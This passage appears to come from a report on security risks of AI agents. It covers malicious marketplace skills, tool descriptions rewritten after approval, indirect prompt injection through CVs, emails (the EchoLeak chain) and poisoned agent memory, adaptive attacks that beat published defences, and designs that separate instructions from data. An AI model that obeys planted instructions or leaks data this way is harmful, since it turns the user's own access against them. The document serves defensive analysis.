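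This approach puts the reduction argument into practice, and it works fairly well. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the scanner caught 95.2 percent of the malicious ones on average. But its precision was 80.2 percent, which means it also flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the harmless ones, about the same rate as Sentry on *MalSkillBench*.

When malicious skills are uncommon, a false alarm rate like that means most flagged skills are harmless. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub, just under 1 percent. If Sentry performed there as it did on the benchmark, it would catch about 617 of them and flag more than 15,000 harmless skills, or some 25 false alarms for every real attack. This estimate is plausible, since Liu and colleagues' search for suspicious patterns produced 27 candidates for every confirmed case. A marketplace that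 wants to clear the false alarms needs people, or very good agents, to examine thousands of files, and hundreds of new skills arrive each day. Vetting still works in principle, but the volume of skills strains it in a way that is characteristic of a scaled risk.

Existing tools look much better against the attacks that criminals actually use. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files past many antivirus programs, caught only 21.6 percent of the whole benchmark but 87.9 percent of the 703 skills from ClawHub, because most of those delivered known kinds of malware. Its low count of four false alarms is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the harmless skills Guo and colleagues chose had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. Even so, someone relying largely on an antivirus service could have stopped most of the malicious skills of early 2026.

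### Malicious skills without malware

ClawHub did roughly that after the reports of February 2026. It had VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, check skills and block those they flagged. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills still available.

Three of the five skills were conventional. Two were presented as assistants for a stock-charting website and used the same fake prerequisite as the first campaign, but with a new server and password stealer. ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one and returned no verdict on the other. The third hid its malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. Another company had exposed this skill in March, but it was still there in mid-May. All of these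 are filtering failures that specialists in malicious email would recognise.

The other two contained nothing an antivirus program would count as malware. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever a user asked a question, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website, with instructions to always recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. Dishonest browser extensions have long inserted such links into pages people were already visiting. Money-radar's publisher also controlled the recommendation itself, which users received as their own assistant's considered advice.

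The remaining skill, letssendit, recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Following its instructions, each agent paid into the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them. Outsiders might then mistake the agents' activity for real public demand and buy in, letting the operator sell at a profit. Promoters have long run this fraud on people, but agents gave them a crowd that would follow written instructions and had access to money.

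OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them, so removal worked on both the agent-specific skills and the rest. The two kinds differ in how they are detected. To object to money-radar, a reviewer has to decide that its advice is biased, which is closer to a financial regulator's work than an antivirus company's.

### Tools that change after approval

Money-radar loaded its list of products from the publisher's website. The publisher could replace the list at any time, and every installed copy would give different advice the next day, even though the skill file that users had approved would not have changed. Similarly, some of the early ClawHub attackers used instructions that sent victims to a public text-sharing page that the attackers could edit.

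Tools on remote MCP servers can change in the same way. The agent receives tool descriptions from the server when it connects, so the server's operator can send a harmless description when the user approves the connection and a different one a month later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The new description might contain an instruction to read a private file and include its contents whenever the model uses the tool. *MCP vulnerability catalog*, by sammorrowdrums, records an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a tool called "add" carried hidden instructions of this sort. The model reads tool descriptions to learn which tools exist, so the attack can begin before anyone uses the tool.

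A compromised software update also turns an approved component into a harmful one, but defenders have more ways to stop and investigate it. The update is a file with a version number, and it has to reach the customer's machine before it can do anything. The customer can refuse it, wait a week to see whether others have trouble, or compare it with the previous release. If something goes wrong, investigators can examine the file. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* recommends turning off automatic downloads from npm, the large public library of JavaScript packages, and reviewing packages before applying them.

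With a remote tool, the customer may have no file. The operator can change the description between sessions, send different text to different users, and restore the original afterwards. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the text came from the operator, who is the one changing it. Keeping a list of approved servers is also difficult. *Exposed by Design* found that 41.6 percent of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement. The researchers take this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, though some of the missing servers may have been short-lived tests or moved to a new address.

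Companies already depend on online services, such as web-based accounting, whose operators change the software whenever they like without asking. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the difference when they write, in *Securing the AI Agent*, that poisoned tool descriptions and rug pulls have "no analogue in traditional software". The new element is how much an operator gains from changing some text. A conventional program that uses an outside currency converter expects a number and reports an error if the converter starts returning English sentences. An agent may act on those sentences, using access that the converter's operator never had, such as access to the user's mailbox.

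Microsoft recommends version pinning for tool definitions, which solves part of the problem. The scaffolding can store a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, and request approval again if the fingerprint changes. A rewritten description is then handled roughly like a software update. But pinning protects only the description. The program behind the tool still runs on someone else's computer, where the operator can change it unseen. The model also reads the results the tool returns, which can't be pinned because they have to vary for the tool to be useful.

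### Where the new risk begins

Flawed code in agents and tool servers is a familiar risk, as are exposed control panels, malicious packages and skills that install malware. Patches, passwords, pinned versions and antivirus software protect against these risks, as they do in other software. The difficulty of vetting skills is a scaled risk because there are so many of them. A tool description that changes after approval is also a scaled risk, because checking it against a stored fingerprint restores the old protection, if someone builds that check into the scaffolding.

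Written instructions that act on the agent itself are a better candidate for a novel risk. Vetting relies on reviewers being able to tell from the code what will run. Anyone can read and reject a blatant instruction like the one in the email skill, but reading is not enough for less blatant text, as the construction of *MalSkillBench* shows. Guo and colleagues' pipeline got 94.5 percent of its code attacks to work in the sandbox, but only 75.8 percent of its attacks through written instructions, even with up to three further attempts at each. When the instructions were in hidden comments or invisible characters, the figure fell to 62.5 percent. The makers of these skills knew what every sentence was for and still could not tell from the text whether the agent would do it, and a reviewer who doesn't know the intention has even less to go on.

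The outcome also depends on which model reads the text, and the reviewer may never see that model. In early 2026, Kaspersky advised people who insisted on running OpenClaw to choose one particular model because it was the best at spotting planted instructions. The same skill can therefore be harmless with one model and dangerous with another. Pinning the skill keeps its text from changing, but that text may have an effect nobody reviewed if the user switches to a cheaper model or the supplier replaces the old one.

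## Instructions hidden in the content an agent reads

A user has to install a skill or connect a tool before its text can influence an agent. But emails, web pages and documents reach the agent during ordinary work, and anyone can write them, so an outsider can plant instructions there without touching the agent's software. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They often compare it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases, but a familiar safeguard against that attack does not work here.

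### A form field and a CV

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a clinic's website lets receptionists look up patients by surname. A carelessly written site works like this:

1. The receptionist types a surname into a form.
2. The site pastes the surname between two quotation marks in a ready-made command that asks for that patient's records.
3. The database receives the result as one string of text and works out which parts are commands and which are values. The quotation marks tell it where the surname begins and ends.
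4. The database carries out the command with the site's own access.

An attacker types a quotation mark followed by a command into the surname field. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the surname and runs the rest, so the attacker may be able to copy or delete the whole patient list. A patient called O'Brien can cause an error on the same site by accident, because the database treats the apostrophe the same way.

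The fix is a parameterised query. The site sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure from that alone. The site sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames on file. If somebody types a command into the form, the database searches for a patient with that text as a surname and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to anticipate specific attacks, because the separation holds for every possible input, and the form still accepts every real surname, including O'Brien. A query written this way is safe from the attack, though developers can forget to use one, as the makers of some MCP servers did.

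The CV case comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where he is a technical director. A recruiter uses a language model to screen applicants:

1. The recruiting software gives the model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements.
2. It adds the candidate's CV to the same block of text.
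3. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the model to approve the application whatever its earlier instructions were.
4. The model processes the whole block and writes a continuation, which may be an approval.

So far, this looks like the attack on the clinic, but it can't be repaired the same way. A database handles commands and values differently, so a developer can make sure it treats a surname only as a value. A language model handles all its input the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence are both made up of tokens, so both affect the prediction.

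Developers have tried to separate instructions from data. They put markers around the CV, tell the model to ignore any instructions between the markers, or train it to give the recruiter's text priority. Each of these makes an attack less likely to work. But even if the software prevents the candidate from forging a marker, the model follows markers only because of its training, and unusual text can override that training. David C describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He thinks it "very possible" that developers will never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

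Removing every instruction from the content would not work either, because an agent often needs to act on what it reads. When a householder asks an agent to pay the plumber, the agent should take the amount from the plumber's email, where the plumber may also ask to be paid by Friday. An email can often legitimately affect what an agent does next, unlike a surname, which should never change a database command. The software would have to distinguish legitimate influences from improper ones, which depends on what the email means.

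### The confused deputy

An attacker who injects a prompt usually wants to use the agent's access, such as its ability to read a mailbox. The programmer Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in 1988 and named it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, on a commercial machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

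The compiler had no malicious code. It had authority from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority for the customer's request. Hardy proposed that customers hand over permission to write to a file along with the file's name. The compiler would then use the customer's permission for the customer's file and its own for the statistics. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler permission to write to it.

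David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In Hardy's case, an engineer can find the line of code that opens the file and decide whose permission should apply. When a model requests a tool, the request results from everything in its input, and no line of code shows whether the user or a stranger's email caused it. David C therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

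He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is a blunt form of Hardy's remedy. After opening a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it could no longer search the user's files. That would prevent many attacks, but it would also keep the assistant from answering the stranger's legitimate question about an order.

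### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information by sending an employee one email, a flaw they called EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack stage by stage.

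The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, with its instructions addressed to the employee rather than to Copilot, and Microsoft's detector for prompt injection missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's app then tried to load an image from the address without the employee clicking on anything. The app only loaded images from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would forward the request to the attacker.

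Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. EchoLeak was a demonstration that, as far as anyone knows, no criminal ever used. Reddy and Gujral therefore use too strong a word when they call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in production.

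Much of EchoLeak fits the reduction argument. The incomplete link filter, the automatic image loading and the approved site that forwarded requests are familiar web problems that Microsoft could patch. But patching them does not stop the model from following instructions in an email, and similar flaws have appeared before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with private data in a web address, though the user had to click a link. ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, affected OpenAI's Deep Research when a user connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the research agent sent the stolen data from the provider's side, so the victim's browser and security software might have no record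 of the request.

### Planted text in an agent's memory

EchoLeak required Copilot to retrieve the malicious email while answering a question. Planted text can last longer if an agent keeps a memory. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes short-term from long-term memory. Short-term memory is the text the model is currently processing, which disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory is usually a database outside the model where the agent saves facts and preferences. The software later searches it for entries relevant to a new task and adds them to the model's input.

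Suppose a stranger sends an email saying that the householder's plumber has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The householder's agent reads the email and makes no payment that day, but saves the number as a fact about the plumber. A month later, the householder asks it to pay the next bill. The software retrieves the saved note and gives it to the model as part of the agent's memory. Nothing then links the account number to the stranger unless the developer made the agent record where each fact came from.

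This delay weakens several safeguards. A detector screening incoming email may not flag a notice about a bank account, and a person watching the agent that day would see no harmful action. Zhang and colleagues warn that long-term planning and memory let dormant threats get past filters that look for immediate danger. Deleting the email or changing the password doesn't remove the note from the agent's memory, so whoever investigates the theft has to search there too.

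Web developers face a similar problem when an attacker leaves a malicious comment that affects everyone who later opens the page. They can fix it by making browsers display comments strictly as text. An agent's memory has no equivalent setting, because saved notes are meant to affect what the agent does later. Developers can label each note with its source and prevent the agent from using notes from strangers to decide where to send money. This is sensible, but it works only if the agent keeps the labels whenever it summarizes or rewrites its notes. Zhang and colleagues describe how this kind of poisoning can happen but do not measure how often it succeeds.

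### Published defences under adaptive attack

Many researchers have published defences that work on the model itself or screen its input, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They suspected that the rates were low because the tests were weak. Developers had usually tried their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker who fails will change the attack.

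Their own attacks worked in a loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended system, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first calculated changes to the text from the model's internal numbers, the second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and the third had a language model mutate promising attacks and keep the best. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work.

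Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two were mainly meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, and automated attacks beat them 96 to 100 percent of the time.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks off trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
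| StruQ | trains the model on example attacks | every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate detector screens the text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | a separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |
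| MELON | repeats the run with a harmless request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of the old fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent. Many of the successful attack texts did not look malicious. Some presented the harmful action as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many legitimate business emails.

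The automated attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of detectors they received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. But the human competitors, who often had little information about the system, also beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of scenarios. The people collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The automated attackers' advantages alone therefore can't explain the high success rates. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

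Defences that depend on a model's learned behaviour are also harder to verify than parameterised queries. A developer can establish that a query is safe by looking at how the program sends it. For a learned defence, the best available evidence is that capable people tried hard to break it and failed, which gives little assurance that the next person will fail too.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers now train their models heavily against prompt injection, and a single attempt has a fairly low chance of succeeding against the best of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 percent. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood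 every attack.

Later figures come mostly from the developers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026 for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. About 0.05 percent of attempts worked when the attacking text came from the user, compared with 3.77 percent when it was in content that the agent read through a tool. The 3.77 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5, because OpenAI used its own test environments.

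Resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticizes Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, described it as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Such tests need constant renewal because developers train against the attacks revealed in earlier rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the security company Gray Swan has run its public competition repeatedly since late 2025, with scenarios that include stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

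A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 100 attempts, that chance is about 39 percent at a success rate of 0.5 percent, about 63 percent at 1 percent, and about 98 percent at 3.77 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level by about the eighth attempt and nearly 100 percent well before the 200th. The most likely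 explanation is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt, so repeated failure suggests that a scenario is hard. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1 percent could mean that one target in a hundred can always be compromised and the rest never can, so a hundred attempts on a single target would be no more likely to succeed than one.

An attacker who will accept any victim doesn't need to know how the weakness is distributed among agents. If the attacker sends the same email to 10,000 agents and the average success rate is 1 percent, the expected number of successes is 100, whether the weakness is spread evenly or concentrated in a few agents. Attackers can also learn from failure, which the formula leaves out, and they can do much of their practising on their own copy of a product. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early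 sign that somebody is refining an attack. This is good advice, but it won't detect practice on the attacker's own copy.

An agent's environment can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, with no extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, adding safeguards only reduced the final attack success rate from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

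### Separating instructions from data outside the model

Ordinary software around a model may be able to separate instructions from data when the model can't do so reliably. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can fool the model. They propose building agents so that untrusted text, once taken in, can't trigger any action with harmful side effects, and they describe six designs that achieve this at least in part.

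The strictest is the action selector. The model translates a customer's request into one item from a fixed menu, such as "show my last order", and never receives the result, so instructions hidden in the result can't affect it. Such an agent is very safe, but it can do little more than match requests to preset actions.

A plan-then-execute agent lists the actions it will take before it reads any outside content, and the software blocks any action not on the list. If an employee asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one message to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add an action or a recipient, but it can still change the text of the message, because the contents of the calendar go into it.

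The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed, divides the agent's work between a model that has tools but never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. To pay the plumber, the first model calls the second to extract the amount from the invoice. Ordinary software stores the result under a label. The first model then issues a payment command using the label in place of the amount, which it never sees, and the software fills in the amount when it runs the command. If the software accepts only a number, a hostile invoice can contain a false amount but cannot make the agent forward the householder's mail.

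CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, extends this idea. The model with authority writes a short program from the user's request before any untrusted content arrives. Conventional software then runs the program, calling the quarantined model whenever it needs to extract something from outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern code-then-execute. Because the program is explicit, software can also trace each value to its source, which helps a person or a rule decide whether that value should go to a given recipient. The guarantee covers the sequence of actions, but as with a fixed plan, planted text in the calendar could still alter the email to the boss.

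The remaining two patterns limit what the model sees at once. Context minimisation removes text that is no longer needed. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the software turns the question into a database search and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. Map-reduce gives each untrusted document to a separate, isolated model and then combines the answers.

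The recruiter needs a map-reduce design. An isolated model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form with entries such as years of experience and highest degree. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. A sentence hidden in a CV might still inflate that candidate's own entries, but it can't make the model reject everybody else. The candidate gains no more than by lying on the CV, so the new risk becomes a familiar one that recruiters already handle through interviews and references.

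The drawback is that the recruiter has to decide in advance what the form contains. If an applicant's two years sailing round the world are relevant, a form with no place for them will leave them out. Other agents would lose more. An agent that answers questions from a database could no longer look at the results, notice that they were insufficient and search again. In the safest design for a coding agent, the agent would see outside software only as a list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most and no explanations or examples. Even paying the plumber would become harder, because the plan would have to cover what to do if an invoice and a reminder disagree. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models.

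These designs support part of the reduction argument because they enforce security from outside the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the fixed plan to an established protection against hijacked programs. But while the clinic's website could still do everything it did before when it used a parameterised query, these designs remove some of the agent's ability to decide what to do based on what it reads. Prompt injection is therefore close to a familiar risk when a developer can fix the agent's steps beforehand, but it is a novel risk when the agent has to choose its next step from what it has just read, because the old safeguard has no full replacement there.

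### The comparison with phishing

One objection is that prompt injection is simply phishing. Criminals have long sent employees emails that appear to come from a supplier or the chief executive, and some employees pay. Companies manage this risk even though they have no equivalent of a parameterised query to protect their staff. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI now views prompt injection much like social engineering, the manipulation of staff, and that sophisticated attempts succeed about half the time before they trigger countermeasures. A countermeasure may still stop the harm, so that figure is not a rate of completed thefts.

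The comparison with an employee is a good one, and in one respect better than the comparison with SQL injection, because both the employee and the agent have to act on messages from outsiders and can mistake a false request for a real one. Several protections for staff also work for agents because they don't depend on anyone noticing the fraud. A company can require a second approval for large payments, confirm a change of bank details by calling a number it already has, and restrict what each employee or agent can access.

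Protections that depend on the individual employee carry over less well to agents. Companies train staff to recognise suspicious messages, but MetaSecAlign and StruQ, two defences that train models on example attacks, failed against new ones. Employees also differ from one another, while copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A clerk who receives 50 strange requests in a morning will probably tell somebody, but an agent that keeps no memory of earlier sessions can't tell the fiftieth attempt from the first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that some attack strategies in the public competition transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. An attacker with access to the same model can also rehearse an attack thousands of times before using it, which a criminal can't do with an accounts clerk.

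Agents carry a risk that other third-party code doesn't, even if hidden instructions work on them exactly as persuasion works on people. Persuasion is a familiar danger for people, and companies deal with it through training, supervision and rules about money. They don't expect an accounting package to start paying a stranger because an invoice contains a convincing sentence. A security team that treats an agent purely as third-party code will check its publisher, signature and version, but those checks don't cover what somebody might later write to the agent.

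## Different behaviour from the same agent on the same task

An agent can also behave unexpectedly without planted instructions, because it may handle the same task differently from one run to the next. This is a problem for safeguards such as patching, which assume that past tests predict later behaviour. Princeton University gave NIST the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in only three of five identical attempts. The airline then has no consistent refund policy, and a customer who is refused can ask again. Similarly, ten journalists asked New York City's government chatbot the same question in 2024 and got differing, incorrect answers.

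### Four sources of variation

Random sampling is the best-known reason the same agent can behave differently on the same task. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes the randomness.

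In practice, a hosted model can still give different answers to the same question at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, traces most of this variation to the way servers combine requests from different customers:

1. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0. If it subtracts the large numbers from each other first, it gets 0.1.
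2. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, which is large at busy times and small at quiet ones.
3. The fastest way to divide the additions among a chip's processing units depends on the size of the batch. The server therefore adds up the numbers for the same request in a different order at different times.
4. The results differ very slightly. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one comes first.
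5. The model continues from whichever token the software chose, so the rest of the answer can be different too.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time the server needed for the same work from 26 seconds to 42.

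Given the same set of requests from all its customers, the server in this experiment would have produced the same outputs. But no customer can see or repeat the other customers' requests, so the result looks random to each of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on the fix the same month. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that besides batching, differences in hardware, software and numerical precision can also make a model's outputs diverge.

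Sensitivity to wording is a third source of variation. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, but their tokens differ, so the model calculates different probabilities from the start. Agents encounter more of this variation than chatbots do, because most of the text they process comes from emails, web pages and tools rather than from their users. For example, a supplier that changes its date format unknowingly changes part of the agent's input.

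The fourth source is a silent model update. The provider usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can replace the model or change its standing instructions while the customer's software stays the same. Princeton University warned NIST that providers release updates frequently, and that each one can alter an agent's reliability in ways that an accuracy score does not capture. Many providers let customers pin a dated version of a model, but they eventually withdraw old versions, and customers then have to move to a newer one. Operators of remote tools can also change them after approval, which creates the same difficulty.

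### Repeatable and predictable

If a developer sets the temperature to 0, uses the corrected calculations and pins the model, the agent becomes deterministic, which means that exactly the same input always produces the same output. This restores part of the old routine of patching. After an incident, an investigator can replay the run and watch the agent make the same mistake, and a developer can check that a fix works on the request that triggered it.

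A deterministic system can still respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Programs that calculate file fingerprints are designed to do this, so changing one letter in a document changes its whole fingerprint. Models are less sensitive, but in the Feynman experiment a rounding error was enough to change an answer, and a change of wording alters the model's input far more than a rounding error.

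Agents also rarely receive the same input twice. A deterministic agent that pays the plumber correctly today is only certain to do so again if the mailbox and bank statement are exactly the same. By next month, the bank statement will show today's payment, the new invoice will have a different number and perhaps a different layout, and the householder may type "settle up with the plumber" instead of "pay the plumber". Testing the agent today doesn't guarantee that it will handle these changes correctly.

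A tester learns nothing by repeating the same request to a deterministic agent, because the second run is bound to match the first. To learn more, the tester has to vary the wording and the surrounding data. Similarly, a customer who repeats a refund request to the airline word for word gets the same answer every time, but another customer with an identical claim may get a different answer by phrasing it differently.

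### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind Princeton University's submission, has the most thorough measurements of this variation. It compares how quickly agents have become more accurate with how quickly they have become more reliable. The version the group described to NIST in March covered 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in May 2026.

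The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and have short answers that a program can mark. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk. An agent passes if the airline's database is in the correct state at the end of the conversation. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

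Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In further runs, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, or changed the names and formats of the data. After each agent finished a task, they asked it how confident it was, and they had another model check the records for broken rules. From these results they calculated twelve measures in four groups. The ranges below come from the group's dashboard at Princeton, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

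| Group | Measure | Lowest to highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome on each run | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
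| Robustness | accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | confidence matches the success rate (calibration) | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | both combined (Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | mildness of the harm when a rule is broken | 0.39–0.88 |

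The outcome score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because both are consistent. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The best agent's average of 0.87 therefore means that it had mixed results across its five runs on roughly 14 to 20 percent of tasks, depending on how evenly the runs split. For the worst agent, which averaged 0.55, the range is 47 to 70 percent.

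Older reports of the study give lower figures. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put outcome consistency between 30 and 75 percent, but its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs were not unanimous, an error several readers pointed out. The old figures are still informative because they amount to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The group also closed several loopholes in GAIA that had let some agents find the correct answers in a file stored with the question or on websites that copied the benchmark.

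The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent across the 15 agents. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Citing the study's earlier version, Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gave the slower rate for customer service, but Rabanser and colleagues found slower progress on GAIA, so Kahn probably swapped the two.

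Newer models show the same pattern. On τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3 percent and a reliability of 0.81, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Four months later, GPT-5.5 reached 79.5 percent and 0.89, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Princeton's *Agent*, a summary page for GPT-5.5, lists a lower accuracy of 62.8 percent on GAIA and an overall consistency of 0.61. According to the tracker's notes, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

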